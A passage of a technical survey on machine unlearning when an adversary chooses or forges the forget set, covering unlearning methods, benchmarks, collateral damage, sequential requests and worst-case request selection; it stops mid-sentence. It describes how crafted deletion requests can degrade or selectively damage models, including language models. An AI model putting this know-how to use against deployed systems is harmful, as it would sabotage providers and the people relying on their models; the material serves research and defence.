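# Machine unlearning when an adversary chooses or corrupts the forget set

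## What is machine unlearning, and what does it take for granted about the forget set?

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work had a legal motive, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). People may have a right to have their data erased, and may exercise it after a company has already trained a model on that data. Deleting the record from the company's database then achieves little, because the model may have memorised it. Training a new model without the record would work, but doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large model, so much of the research looks for cheaper methods.

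Somebody has to tell the provider which data the model should forget. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow in which the person who contributed the data sends a request, and the provider chooses and runs an algorithm that suits the data and the model. Most methods assume the sender is honest, but an adversary can send a request as easily as anyone else.

A learning algorithm $A$ turns a training set $D$ into a model $A(D)$. The *forget set* $D_f$ contains the training items named in an unlearning request, and the *retain set* $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ contains the rest, which the model should still reflect. Researchers measure general performance on *held-out data*, which is not used in training or unlearning. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes $A(D)$ and $D_f$, often with some of $D_r$, and returns a new model. The ideal output is $A(D_r)$, the model that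 training without the forget set would have produced.

Training involves chance (in the starting weights and the order of the data), so the comparison has to run between distributions of models. A common definition asks that, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[A(D_r)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),D_f,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the harder it is to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. When both are zero the two distributions coincide.

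Under this definition, a model can successfully unlearn the forget set and still perform well on it. Suppose a classifier has to forget one photograph of a cat. It should still label that photograph "cat" if the other cats in the retain set would have taught it to. Unlearning should remove only what the model learned only from that photograph, and a method that removes more has *over-unlearned*.

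Triantafillou and colleagues point out that many projects described as unlearning aim to remove more than the specific examples in the forget set. A developer who wants a model to lose dangerous knowledge of biology, for instance, supplies some examples and hopes that the model will lose the whole concept. The forget set is then a sample of a larger category, and it does not determine that category's boundaries. The algorithm has to extrapolate, so whoever picks the sample has some influence over material that is not in the request.

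### Exact unlearning

Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ satisfies the definition trivially. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), an exact method that takes less computation. SISA splits the training data into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs at prediction time, most simply by majority vote. Each item is in exactly one shard, so the provider has to retrain only one model to delete it. Within a shard, the provider adds the data to training one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the deleted item was added.

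SISA's speed-up depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the harder ImageNet task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points.

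Exact methods have a security advantage because they retrain without the items to be forgotten. If a forged item was never in the training data, a request to remove it may trigger unnecessary retraining, but it gives the attacker no new way to steer the weights. However, *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) still describes efficient exact unlearning for neural networks as an open question. Most work on large models therefore uses approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights.

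### Approximate unlearning

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write the usual objective as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta).$$

The optimiser searches for weights $\theta$ that make the sum small. The first term rewards forgetting, the second penalises loss on the retained data, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between them.

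*Gradient ascent* (GA) uses the first term alone. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to output $y$ on input $x$. GA minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is ordinary training in reverse: each step makes the original answer less likely. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so the expression has no floor, and nothing in it marks the point at which the model has forgotten enough. In practice the provider stops after a set number of steps.

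Two variants add a retain term. *Gradient difference* uses the normal training loss on retain examples, so the optimiser raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain examples. The second variant adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the new model's predictions on retain examples drift from the original model's. In both variants, the protection comes from the retain examples the algorithm sees, which may be few. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) draws one retain example for each forget example, to keep the computation in proportion to the size of the request.

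*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) changes the forget term instead. For each forget example, let $\rho$ be the probability that the current model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. NPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating shows the effect. On each example NPO's gradient equals GA's, multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. At the start $\rho=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly as GA does. As the forgotten answer becomes less likely, the multiplier shrinks towards zero and the push fades. This slows the runaway without saying anything about which other knowledge should survive.

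The last main form does not use the reversed loss. The provider pairs each forget question with a reply such as "I don't know" (Maini and colleagues used 100 phrasings) and fine-tunes the model on those pairs along with retain examples. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression, meaning the knowledge may remain in the weights even though it doesn't appear in the outputs.

### The assumption

None of these formulas checks that the forget items were in the training set. Gradient ascent on a picture changes the weights just as readily whether or not the model was trained on it. Huang and colleagues write that the literature generally overlooks the assumption that $D_f \subset D$. A request is *genuine* if all its items were in the training data, whatever the sender's motive, and *forged* if any item was not, or has been changed since.

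A provider that has kept no training data cannot easily tell a genuine request from a forged one. It could store a hash, a short fingerprint, of every item and compare incoming requests with those. But an honest person's copy of a photograph often differs slightly from the copy used in training, since saving it again as a JPEG alters the pixels. The provider therefore has to accept near matches, including those sent by a careful forger.

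With language models, it is harder to decide what the forget set should contain, because a model may have learned a single fact from many documents. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding all of them to looking for a needle in a haystack. Usually, the person making the request is asked to supply the text instead. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) warns that this practice can be abused and proposes that users name only the target and the provider work out the rest.

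### The attacker

Attackers differ in what they control. The weakest only chooses which items to submit, all of them real training data that the provider may well feel obliged to delete. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) studies this kind of attacker, who files legitimate removal requests selected so that the model also loses its knowledge of another entity that nobody asked to remove. A stronger attacker also controls the content, and can alter pixels in an image or insert words into a text before submitting it. The strongest also supplied some of the original training data, and could have planted something there for a later deletion request to activate.

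Attackers also differ in what they know. In the *white-box* setting, they have the model's weights and can compute how each change to the forget set would alter the model after unlearning. In the *black-box* setting, they see only outputs or losses. A black-box attack can still be impractical, though. The method of Huang and colleagues repeatedly measures the loss on the retain set after unlearning a trial forget set, and a live service is unlikely to allow that many trials. A more plausible approach is to prepare the request on a stand-in model and hope the effect carries over to the real one. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge* reports that this works with a stand-in from the same model family.

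Huang and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for general damage, where performance falls on everything, from attacks that aim for targeted damage, where it falls on one class or subject and stays nearly normal elsewhere. Targeted damage is harder for a provider to notice because overall accuracy may barely change.

An attacker might also just want to force extra retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues did not study that motive, and they modelled users who withdraw their own data, but their results suggest how such an attack would work. Sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard, so with 20 shards, about 60 evenly spread requests would eliminate that saving, though slicing would still save some work.

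### Who asks for deletion, and who grants it

Papers most often cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as the motive for unlearning. Its Article 17 lets people demand the erasure of personal data when, for example, they withdraw consent or the holder processed the data unlawfully. Copyright is another motive. The *New York Times*, for instance, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety is a third, though in that case the developer usually decides what to remove. Privacy and copyright requests are easier for a stranger to abuse because they come from outsiders.

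There is little public evidence that providers accept unlearning requests for trained models. Huang and colleagues rated the immediate risk of their attack as low in 2024 because unlearning was not yet widely used. By August 2026, some AI companies were telling musicians that songs could be removed from a model after training. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), a music trade article, treats that claim as open to dispute. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, describes current methods as largely heuristic and calls for tests against adaptive attackers before anyone relies on unlearning as a security control in high-stakes settings. On this evidence, the harm from dishonest requests is mostly a prediction about services that may be offered later.

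### Two benchmarks for language models

Experiments on language models rely heavily on TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues that contains 200 fictional authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers know that the model learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. They can therefore train the ideal comparison model with little compute, by fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

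*Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model resembles that comparison model. For each forget question, the *truth ratio* divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, with all probabilities adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models, and its p-value is the forget quality score. A high score means that the test detected no significant difference between the models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, counts any score above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. None of the original baselines (GA, gradient difference, the KL penalty and "I don't know" training) met that threshold on the 1% split.

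Later methods pass easily, but *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models with forget quality above 0.91 still leaked the targeted information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses to adversarial prompts, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Those models forgot too little. A malicious request exploits the opposite failure, forgetting too much, so the other score is the relevant one for detecting it.

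*Model utility* combines three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer (ROUGE-L recall), and a rescaled truth ratio. Maini and colleagues take each measure on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts, then report the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, which falls sharply if any one of them is very low. The score therefore drops when a model loses a whole area, but it is poor at detecting targeted damage. The NPO paper, following the original set-up, scores at most 300 randomly drawn question-answer pairs, which on average would include fewer than two of the 20 questions about any one retained author. An attack could completely erase the model's knowledge of that author and barely change the score.

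RWKU, the benchmark of Jin and colleagues, uses 200 famous people whom models learned about in pretraining. It supplies only each target's name and a short description, with no forget set or retain set, so the experimenters had the model write texts about each person and used those as the forget set. Its 13,131 forget probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts, scored by ROUGE-L recall, where lower is better. Another 11,379 *neighbour* probes cover closely related facts that the model should retain. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should fail to name the author of *The Shining* but still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Separate tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

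Neighbour probes can detect a loss of related knowledge that broad tests miss. When Jin and colleagues applied NPO to all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the forget score fell from 79.6 to 26.2 and the neighbour score from 90.7 to 72.6. The model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.7 to 64.8.

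## Why does an honest request damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove?

When Jin and colleagues applied NPO to Llama 3, the model lost some related facts it should have kept, even though nobody had tampered with the forget set. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so a change that makes one answer less likely changes other answers too. A short calculation shows what determines the size of this side effect and why forged items can make it much larger.

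### One step of gradient ascent

Let $L_f$ and $L_r$ be the average training losses on the forget set and the retain set, with gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta g_f$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the retain loss:

$$\Delta L_r \;\approx\; \eta\, g_r^{\top} g_f \;+\; \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g_f^{\top} H_r\, g_f .$$

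The first term is the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, in which case a weight change that raises the loss on the forget items also raises it on the retained ones. The second term is half the squared step size times the curvature of the retain loss along the forget gradient. $H_r$, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, gives its curvature in each direction.

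If the request is genuine, training has already tied the two gradients together. Training minimises the total loss $n_f L_f + n_r L_r$, where $n_f$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of items in the two sets. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

$$g_r = -\frac{n_f}{n_r}\, g_f, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta L_r \approx -\,\eta\,\frac{n_f}{n_r}\,\lVert g_f\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g_f^{\top} H_r\, g_f .$$

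The first term is now negative, so a very small step of unlearning slightly improves the fit to the retain set, because including the forget items in training had shifted the minimum away from the weights that best fit the retain set. The damage comes from the curvature term. If the forget set is 1% of the training data and the step size is 0.1, this term outweighs the gain once the curvature along the forget gradient exceeds about 0.2.

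In practice this protection is weak. Training of large models stops before reaching a minimum, and even a model that starts at one leaves it after the first step. The protection also applies only to the total retain loss, so the loss on one retained author can rise while the losses on the others fall by more.

A forged item's gradient was never part of the sum that training brought to zero, so it can have any direction and length that an input can produce. If every item in the request is forged, the retain set is the whole training set, whose gradient is zero at the minimum. The first term is then zero, and the damage depends on the curvature in the direction the forger has found.

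The size of an update is a poor guide to the harm it does, because the harm also depends on the update's direction. Suppose the retain loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, the retain gradient is zero, and the step size is 0.1. A forget gradient of length 1 along the flatter direction raises the retain loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times 1 = 0.005$, while one of the same length along the steeper direction raises it by 0.5. If a gradient of length 1 has a tenth of its squared length in the steeper direction and the rest in the flatter one, it raises the loss by about 0.055.

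### Many steps

Unlearning takes many steps, and their effects build up. Ten equal steps in one direction move the weights ten times as far as one step and, in this approximation, raise the retain loss a hundred times as much. In the steep direction of the example, the increase grows from 0.5 to 50.

Nothing in gradient ascent stops this movement, because the loss on a forget item has no upper bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* analyzes this for a simple linear classifier. Once the classifier gives an item's true label almost no probability, the gradient for that item settles at a constant length. The distance the weights travel therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, even after the item has been forgotten.

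The same paper reports that when a language model unlearned TOFU's 5% split, its utility quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, since a model retrained without that split's authors would not write gibberish about them. The paper calls this failure *catastrophic collapse*.

NPO's shrinking multiplier slows the collapse. In the simple classifier, the distance the weights move grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the paper describes the progress towards collapse as exponentially slower. NPO combined with a retain loss was the first method to give reasonable results when the request covered half of TOFU or more, whereas earlier methods already struggled at 10%.

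NPO-based training can still collapse if it runs for long enough. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) used NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to make forgetting harder to reverse, to remove the Harry Potter books from a model. After enough steps, the model's score for knowledge of the retain set fell to nearly zero, as it did with gradient ascent.

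### How far the damage spreads

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how the damage changes with distance from the forget set. They grouped Wikipedia passages into 10 topics and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They ran three unlearning methods, gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own predictions, with the answers to be forgotten made less likely. After each run they tested the model on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on the nine remaining topics.

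The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model's perplexity on a text doubles, the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it had twice as many equally likely options. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same topic and 2.42 times on distant topics. In terms of loss, the rise on distant topics was a little over half the rise on the forget set. In all six combinations of model and method, average damage was greatest on the forget set and least on distant topics.

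Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues also tested the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent on multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, by 3.6 on the same topic and by 2.9 on distant topics. This is the same order as for perplexity, but the loss on distant topics looks much milder than perplexity suggests. The models had already lost accuracy on distant topics when forgetting was still far from complete. They still answered 52.1% of the questions about the forget set correctly, down from 61.4%.

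The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did much less damage, but they also had much less effect on their targets. Perplexity on the forget set rose only to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its original value. These runs therefore don't show that either method is more selective than gradient ascent, which Su and colleagues ran without any retain term. A fair comparison would first bring all three methods to the same level of forgetting.

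The damage also depended on the forget set. With the method and its settings fixed, forgetting some topics caused wider damage than forgetting others, and knowledge of some topics was damaged more, whichever topic the model was forgetting. Su and colleagues could predict part of this variation before unlearning, mainly from how close the forget and test passages were in meaning.

### Knowledge holes

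An average over many passages can hide a complete failure on particular questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for such failures directly. It defines a *knowledge hole* as a well-formed question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

To search the area near the forget set, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the set. If a forget item explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, for example, a question might concern mixing ingredients in cooking. To search more distant areas, they trained another model by reinforcement learning to write valid questions that drew the worst possible answers from the unlearned model. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

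The study used three unlearning methods to remove 50 harmful examples from Mistral-7B: gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO with a retain loss, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers. It used a fourth method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. RMU pushes the model's internal activations for forget texts towards a random vector and holds those for retain texts in place. The table compares the share of answers that scored 1 after unlearning with results on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. MT-Bench grades written answers out of 10.

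| Method | Nearby questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

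Before unlearning, none of the nearby questions scored 1, and at most 1% of the searched ones did. The 98.7% figure shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but it is not the failure rate an ordinary user would meet. Ko and colleagues kept a searched question only if it had drawn the worst kind of answer during the search, and RMU's final set contained just 75 questions. The nearby questions give a better idea of the ordinary failure rate, because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Between about a third and three quarters of them failed.

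MMLU scores hardly changed in any of these runs. The test only requires choosing among given answers, which a model may still manage when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The RMU model, for instance, could not produce a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences. MT-Bench showed more of the damage, with scores falling by up to 1.6 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose for the three methods that used its questions as retain data. Retain data thus seems to protect whatever resembles it, and a benchmark drawn from the same source can make the model look less damaged than it is.

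An obvious repair is to add the failed questions to the retain data. Ko and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the LLMU model on the failed questions they had found. With ordinary training, the model recovered completely on the nearby questions, but it again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts, and 65.5% of the questions found in a new search scored 1. With a KL penalty instead, only 15.0% of the questions found in a new search scored 1, but the model gave harmful answers to 90% of the forget prompts.

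They then added the holes to the retain set, started again from the original model, and repeated this for three rounds. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the share of searched questions scoring 1 stayed high, at 87.1%, 94.9% and 91.7%, because each new model had holes in new places. The retain set in these experiments had 817 examples. No set of that size can represent everything a language model knows, and the optimiser can damage knowledge wherever the set has no examples.

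### One request after another

A provider that offers unlearning as a service will receive requests throughout a model's life, and together they could do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Under the quadratic approximation, ten requests that push the weights the same distance in the same direction do a hundred times the damage of one, while ten that push the same distance in directions that do not interact do only ten times the damage.

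Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B one request at a time. A single round of unlearning had little effect on the retain set, but after only 25 requests the model's accuracy had fallen sharply on both the forget and retain sets. They attribute the decline to overlap between requests, unstable optimisation from one request to the next, and a gradual drift of the weights from their original values.

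Suppose one person asks the provider to delete a text that begins "My name is Alice", and another asks it to delete one that begins "My name is Bob". Unlearning either text lowers the probability of the words they share, "My name is". After many such requests, the model loses ordinary words that it needs everywhere, even though nobody asked to remove them.

Xu and colleagues' system, FIT, tries to limit this damage partly by unlearning less. It skips passages that look redundant with earlier requests, unless leaving one out would noticeably change the model's loss on the new request. This exception is meant to keep a passage about "Bob" from being skipped as a copy of one about "Alice". FIT also picks a gentler unlearning method for data the model is more sensitive to, and it updates only the layers most relevant to each request. Xu and colleagues ran up to 300 requests in sequence on five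 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they report that general ability held up well. However, any passage the filter wrongly skips stays in the model.

Later requests can also disturb earlier deletions. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) treats each completed request as a level of forgetting that later updates should leave unchanged. A later update can move the model back, which restores the deleted information, or further in the same direction, which removes more than the first request called for and reduces utility further. Even training on retain examples can bring forgotten content back. The provider can't simply test for these changes, because in the paper's setting it no longer has the earlier forget sets. The proposed method instead keeps each update out of the directions that matter to those sets.

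Protecting earlier results too strictly may make later unlearning harder. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes models that gradually lose the ability to forget. Each round of unlearning adds constraints on how the weights may move, until too little freedom remains for the next request. The paper leaves language models to future work, so it is unknown how soon a large one would reach that state.

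### Facts the model never learned

In the cases so far, the forget set has matched what the model learned. An honest person often cannot supply such a set, because nobody outside the company can see which facts about them the model has memorised, so the natural response is to list everything. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when part of the list was never in the model. Such a request is forged in the sense defined earlier, even though the sender does not intend to deceive.

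The experiment targeted 20 of TOFU's fictional authors and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five. Llama-2-7B learned the first two groups, along with everything about the other 180 authors. One unlearning request covered only the first group. The other also included the third group, which the model had never seen. The table gives the probability of the correct answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent. For the retained authors, it also gives the ROUGE-L recall of the model's answers.

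| | Learned and requested | Learned but left out of the request | Retained authors | Retained authors, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Request with learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 0.640 |
| Request with never-learned facts added | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 | 0.609 |

Adding facts that the model never knew to the request barely improved the forgetting of the facts it did know, but it left the retained authors with a probability of 0.412 instead of 0.658. The extra forgetting does not fully explain this difference. At step 36, the request with the added facts had only reached 0.410 on the requested facts, and the retained authors were already down to 0.485.

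By ROUGE-L, however, the difference at step 60 is only about three points out of a hundred. The model assigned much lower probabilities to answers about the retained authors, but the answers it wrote were nearly as good as after the accurate request. Kim and colleagues write that such requests severely degrade utility, which is true of the probabilities but much less so of the text a user would read.

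The explanation uses the first term of the loss expansion. The gradient of a mixed request is the average of its parts' gradients, weighted by the size of each part, so each part's contribution to the retain damage can be measured separately. Throughout the run, the dot product with the retain gradient was far larger for the invented, never-learned facts than for the learned ones. This fits the argument about forged items. Training had balanced the learned facts against everything else, but the model had no stored knowledge of the invented ones to erase, so trying to unlearn them changed whatever it uses to answer questions of that kind.

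The table also shows why people have reason to send long lists. Facts that the model had learned but that the request left out lost little more probability than facts about unrelated authors (0.624 against 0.658), so forgetting some facts about a person did not spread to the others. An item left out of the request may therefore stay in the model, but adding too many items damages the answers about other people.

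Kim and colleagues propose building the list from the model's own answers. Their method, CONFS (confession-to-forget-set), starts with only the person's name and asks the target model about the person several times. A second language model breaks the answers into single facts, such as the title of a book the person wrote. CONFS then asks the target model for further details, such as the book's year of publication. It turns every fact into a question, puts each question to the target model five more times, and drops the facts that the model does not repeat consistently.

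On TOFU's 10% split, this reduced the damage. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the probability of correct answers about retained authors was 0.621 with the CONFS forget set and 0.331 with the benchmark's own, perfectly accurate one. The model forgot somewhat less with CONFS, which left the target facts at 0.372 instead of 0.303. CONFS led to both better forgetting and better retention than a forget set built from texts the model had written about its targets, as in RWKU, which also doesn't use the training data.

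In the CONFS forget sets, 54% of the facts were not among those the model had learned from TOFU, compared with 68% in the RWKU-style sets and 91% in sets made by simply asking a language model for question-and-answer pairs. Retain loss rose in the same order, by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53. CONFS also keeps a false statement if the model repeats it reliably, which is reasonable because the model would repeat it to users too. CONFS therefore finds what a model will say about a person, which may differ from what its training data contained.

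### Incomplete and rewritten text

Errors in wording seem to matter much less than errors in content. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning on clean forget texts with unlearning on damaged copies. To make the copies, they hid random tokens, had the model paraphrase the texts, or had it paraphrase them with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. They did not study deliberate attacks.

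One experiment used RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on questions about that material fell from 63.9% to 32.3% with the clean texts, 33.8% when 30% of the tokens were missing, and 31.4% with the paraphrases. MMLU scores stayed within about half a point of the clean run, and the models' wrong answers overlapped by more than 93%. Above roughly 30% missing tokens, forgetting weakened, and general performance improved slightly because the model lost less knowledge overall. Very strong watermarks also weakened forgetting because they made the text repetitive and clumsy.

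Wang and colleagues attribute this to a few important words that survive when a text is altered. They had a language model mark the tokens most relevant to biosecurity, and found that most of these survived paraphrasing and watermarking. Unlearning on the marked tokens alone worked about as well as unlearning on the full texts. A paraphrase still contains most of what the model learned from the original text, unlike the extra facts in the TOFU experiment, which the model had never learned.

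The results on the Harry Potter books are less reassuring than the paper's summary, which reports minimal loss of utility and strong suppression of privacy leakage. NPO almost completely removed the model's ability to recite the books, whatever the state of the forget texts. But the model's score on retained knowledge fell from 66.9 before unlearning to 57.2 with clean texts and 50.7 with paraphrases. Paraphrases also left more evidence that the books had been in the training data. On a test of whether an outsider could detect this, where zero is ideal, the score improved from −57.5 to −42.1 with clean texts but only to −53.4 with paraphrases.

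### Which texts to choose

Many realistic requests don't include the texts to unlearn. A songwriter might ask a company to stop its model from reproducing a song, and the company has to decide which data to unlearn. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for this decision built from 4,616 songs in the American charts and 50 books. Each request names 50 works. The benchmark then counts the passages that the model can still continue word for word, separately for the named works and for all the others. A passage counts if the model gives the exact next 100 characters a probability of at least 0.001.

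The choice is hard because a well-known text rarely appears in only one document. Jha and colleagues found pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in a single training corpus. On the web, they found its words in a computer program and a sandwich review. New works can also contain old text. A song by The Weeknd matched text in a corpus older than the song because the song quotes a 1910 poem.

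They first built forget sets with ordinary search tools, which looked for keywords or exact matches in the training data, and unlearned them with SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. Averaged over six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this removed only 21% to 22% of the passages the request targeted, and 23% to 26% of passages from works it didn't name. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, losing more than half of the passages from other works and at most 29% of the targeted ones.

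Better search would not have solved the problem. In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues skipped the search and unlearned exactly the passages they would later test the model on. This removed 99.4% of the target passages, but also 86.3% of the passages from other works. General ability fell by 5.5 points on average, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B also lost 21.9 points on factual questions about the songs and books, although someone who asks for a model to stop reciting a work isn't asking for it to forget what the work is about.

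The unlearning method greatly affected some of these losses. With the same forget sets, UNDIAL removed all the target passages from three of the models with no average loss of general ability, but it also removed 84.1% of the passages from other works. With the sets from keyword search, SimNPO suppressed 10.5% of the target passages, RMU 32.8% and UNDIAL 98.2%, so results for one combination of forget set and method are a poor guide to results for another. No combination that strongly suppressed the target passages left most of the other works intact.

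Jha and colleagues suggest that the works share support in the training data, so weakening one weakens others. Their experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that the model learned to stop continuing passages from songs and books in general, since every forget example was 100 characters of one followed by the next 100. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a test for such damage in models that process images as well as text. It takes generic patterns from the responses in a forget set, such as step-by-step instructions, and applies them to harmless topics. If a model fails on those, the form of the forget set caused the damage, and choosing texts by their subject would not prevent it.

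## How much harm can a request do if everything in it really was training data?

A provider that keeps its training data can block invented items by finding the training image closest to each submitted image and unlearning that one instead. Huang and colleagues proposed this protocol and tested what an attacker could still do under it. Altered pixels never reach the unlearning algorithm, so the attacker controls only which training images go into the request.

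### Ten images out of 50,000

Huang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". They drew 3,000 random selections of training images at each of several sizes, unlearned each selection by gradient ascent, and measured the error on the retain set. With ten images, a normal selection left an error of 3.8%, while the worst of the 3,000 left 30.9%.

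The search was crude, and there are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from 50,000, so more harmful selections very probably exist. But a real attacker could only choose images they can claim as their own.

Small requests were the most dangerous because they tend to produce larger unlearning steps. Each of these requests fitted into one batch, so unlearning was a single step along the average gradient of the chosen images. After training, the gradients of all the items average to roughly zero. If the squared length of a single item's gradient is $\sigma^2$ on average, the average gradient of $n$ random items therefore has an expected squared length of about $\sigma^2/n$. The curvature term in the retain loss grows with that squared length, so a random request for ten images should do roughly ten times the damage of a random request for 100. Careful selection can increase the damage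 further. If the ten gradients all have the same length and direction, nothing cancels, and the squared length of their average is $\sigma^2$ rather than about $\sigma^2/10$.

The results for randomly chosen images fit this explanation. When Huang and colleagues unlearned ten random images, test accuracy varied by about 3.9 points either way between selections. With 100 images, it varied by about 0.2 points.

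Nearly all of the damage in the worst case comes from gradient ascent, and very little from the loss of ten images. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with exact unlearning, using 500 random selections at each size. The model became slightly more vulnerable as requests grew, because retraining had less data to learn from, which is the opposite of the pattern for gradient ascent. The two worst cases are not strictly comparable, since 500 tries search less thoroughly than 3,000. Still, a CIFAR-10 classifier can lose a lot of data before its accuracy drops much. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained one without a random fifth of its training images and measured 94.0% accuracy on test images, about half a point lower than when they left out a random twentieth.

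For simple models there is even a guarantee. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, prove a bound for losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least $M$ and change by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the weights. Retraining without $n_f$ of $N$ items then moves the best weights by at most

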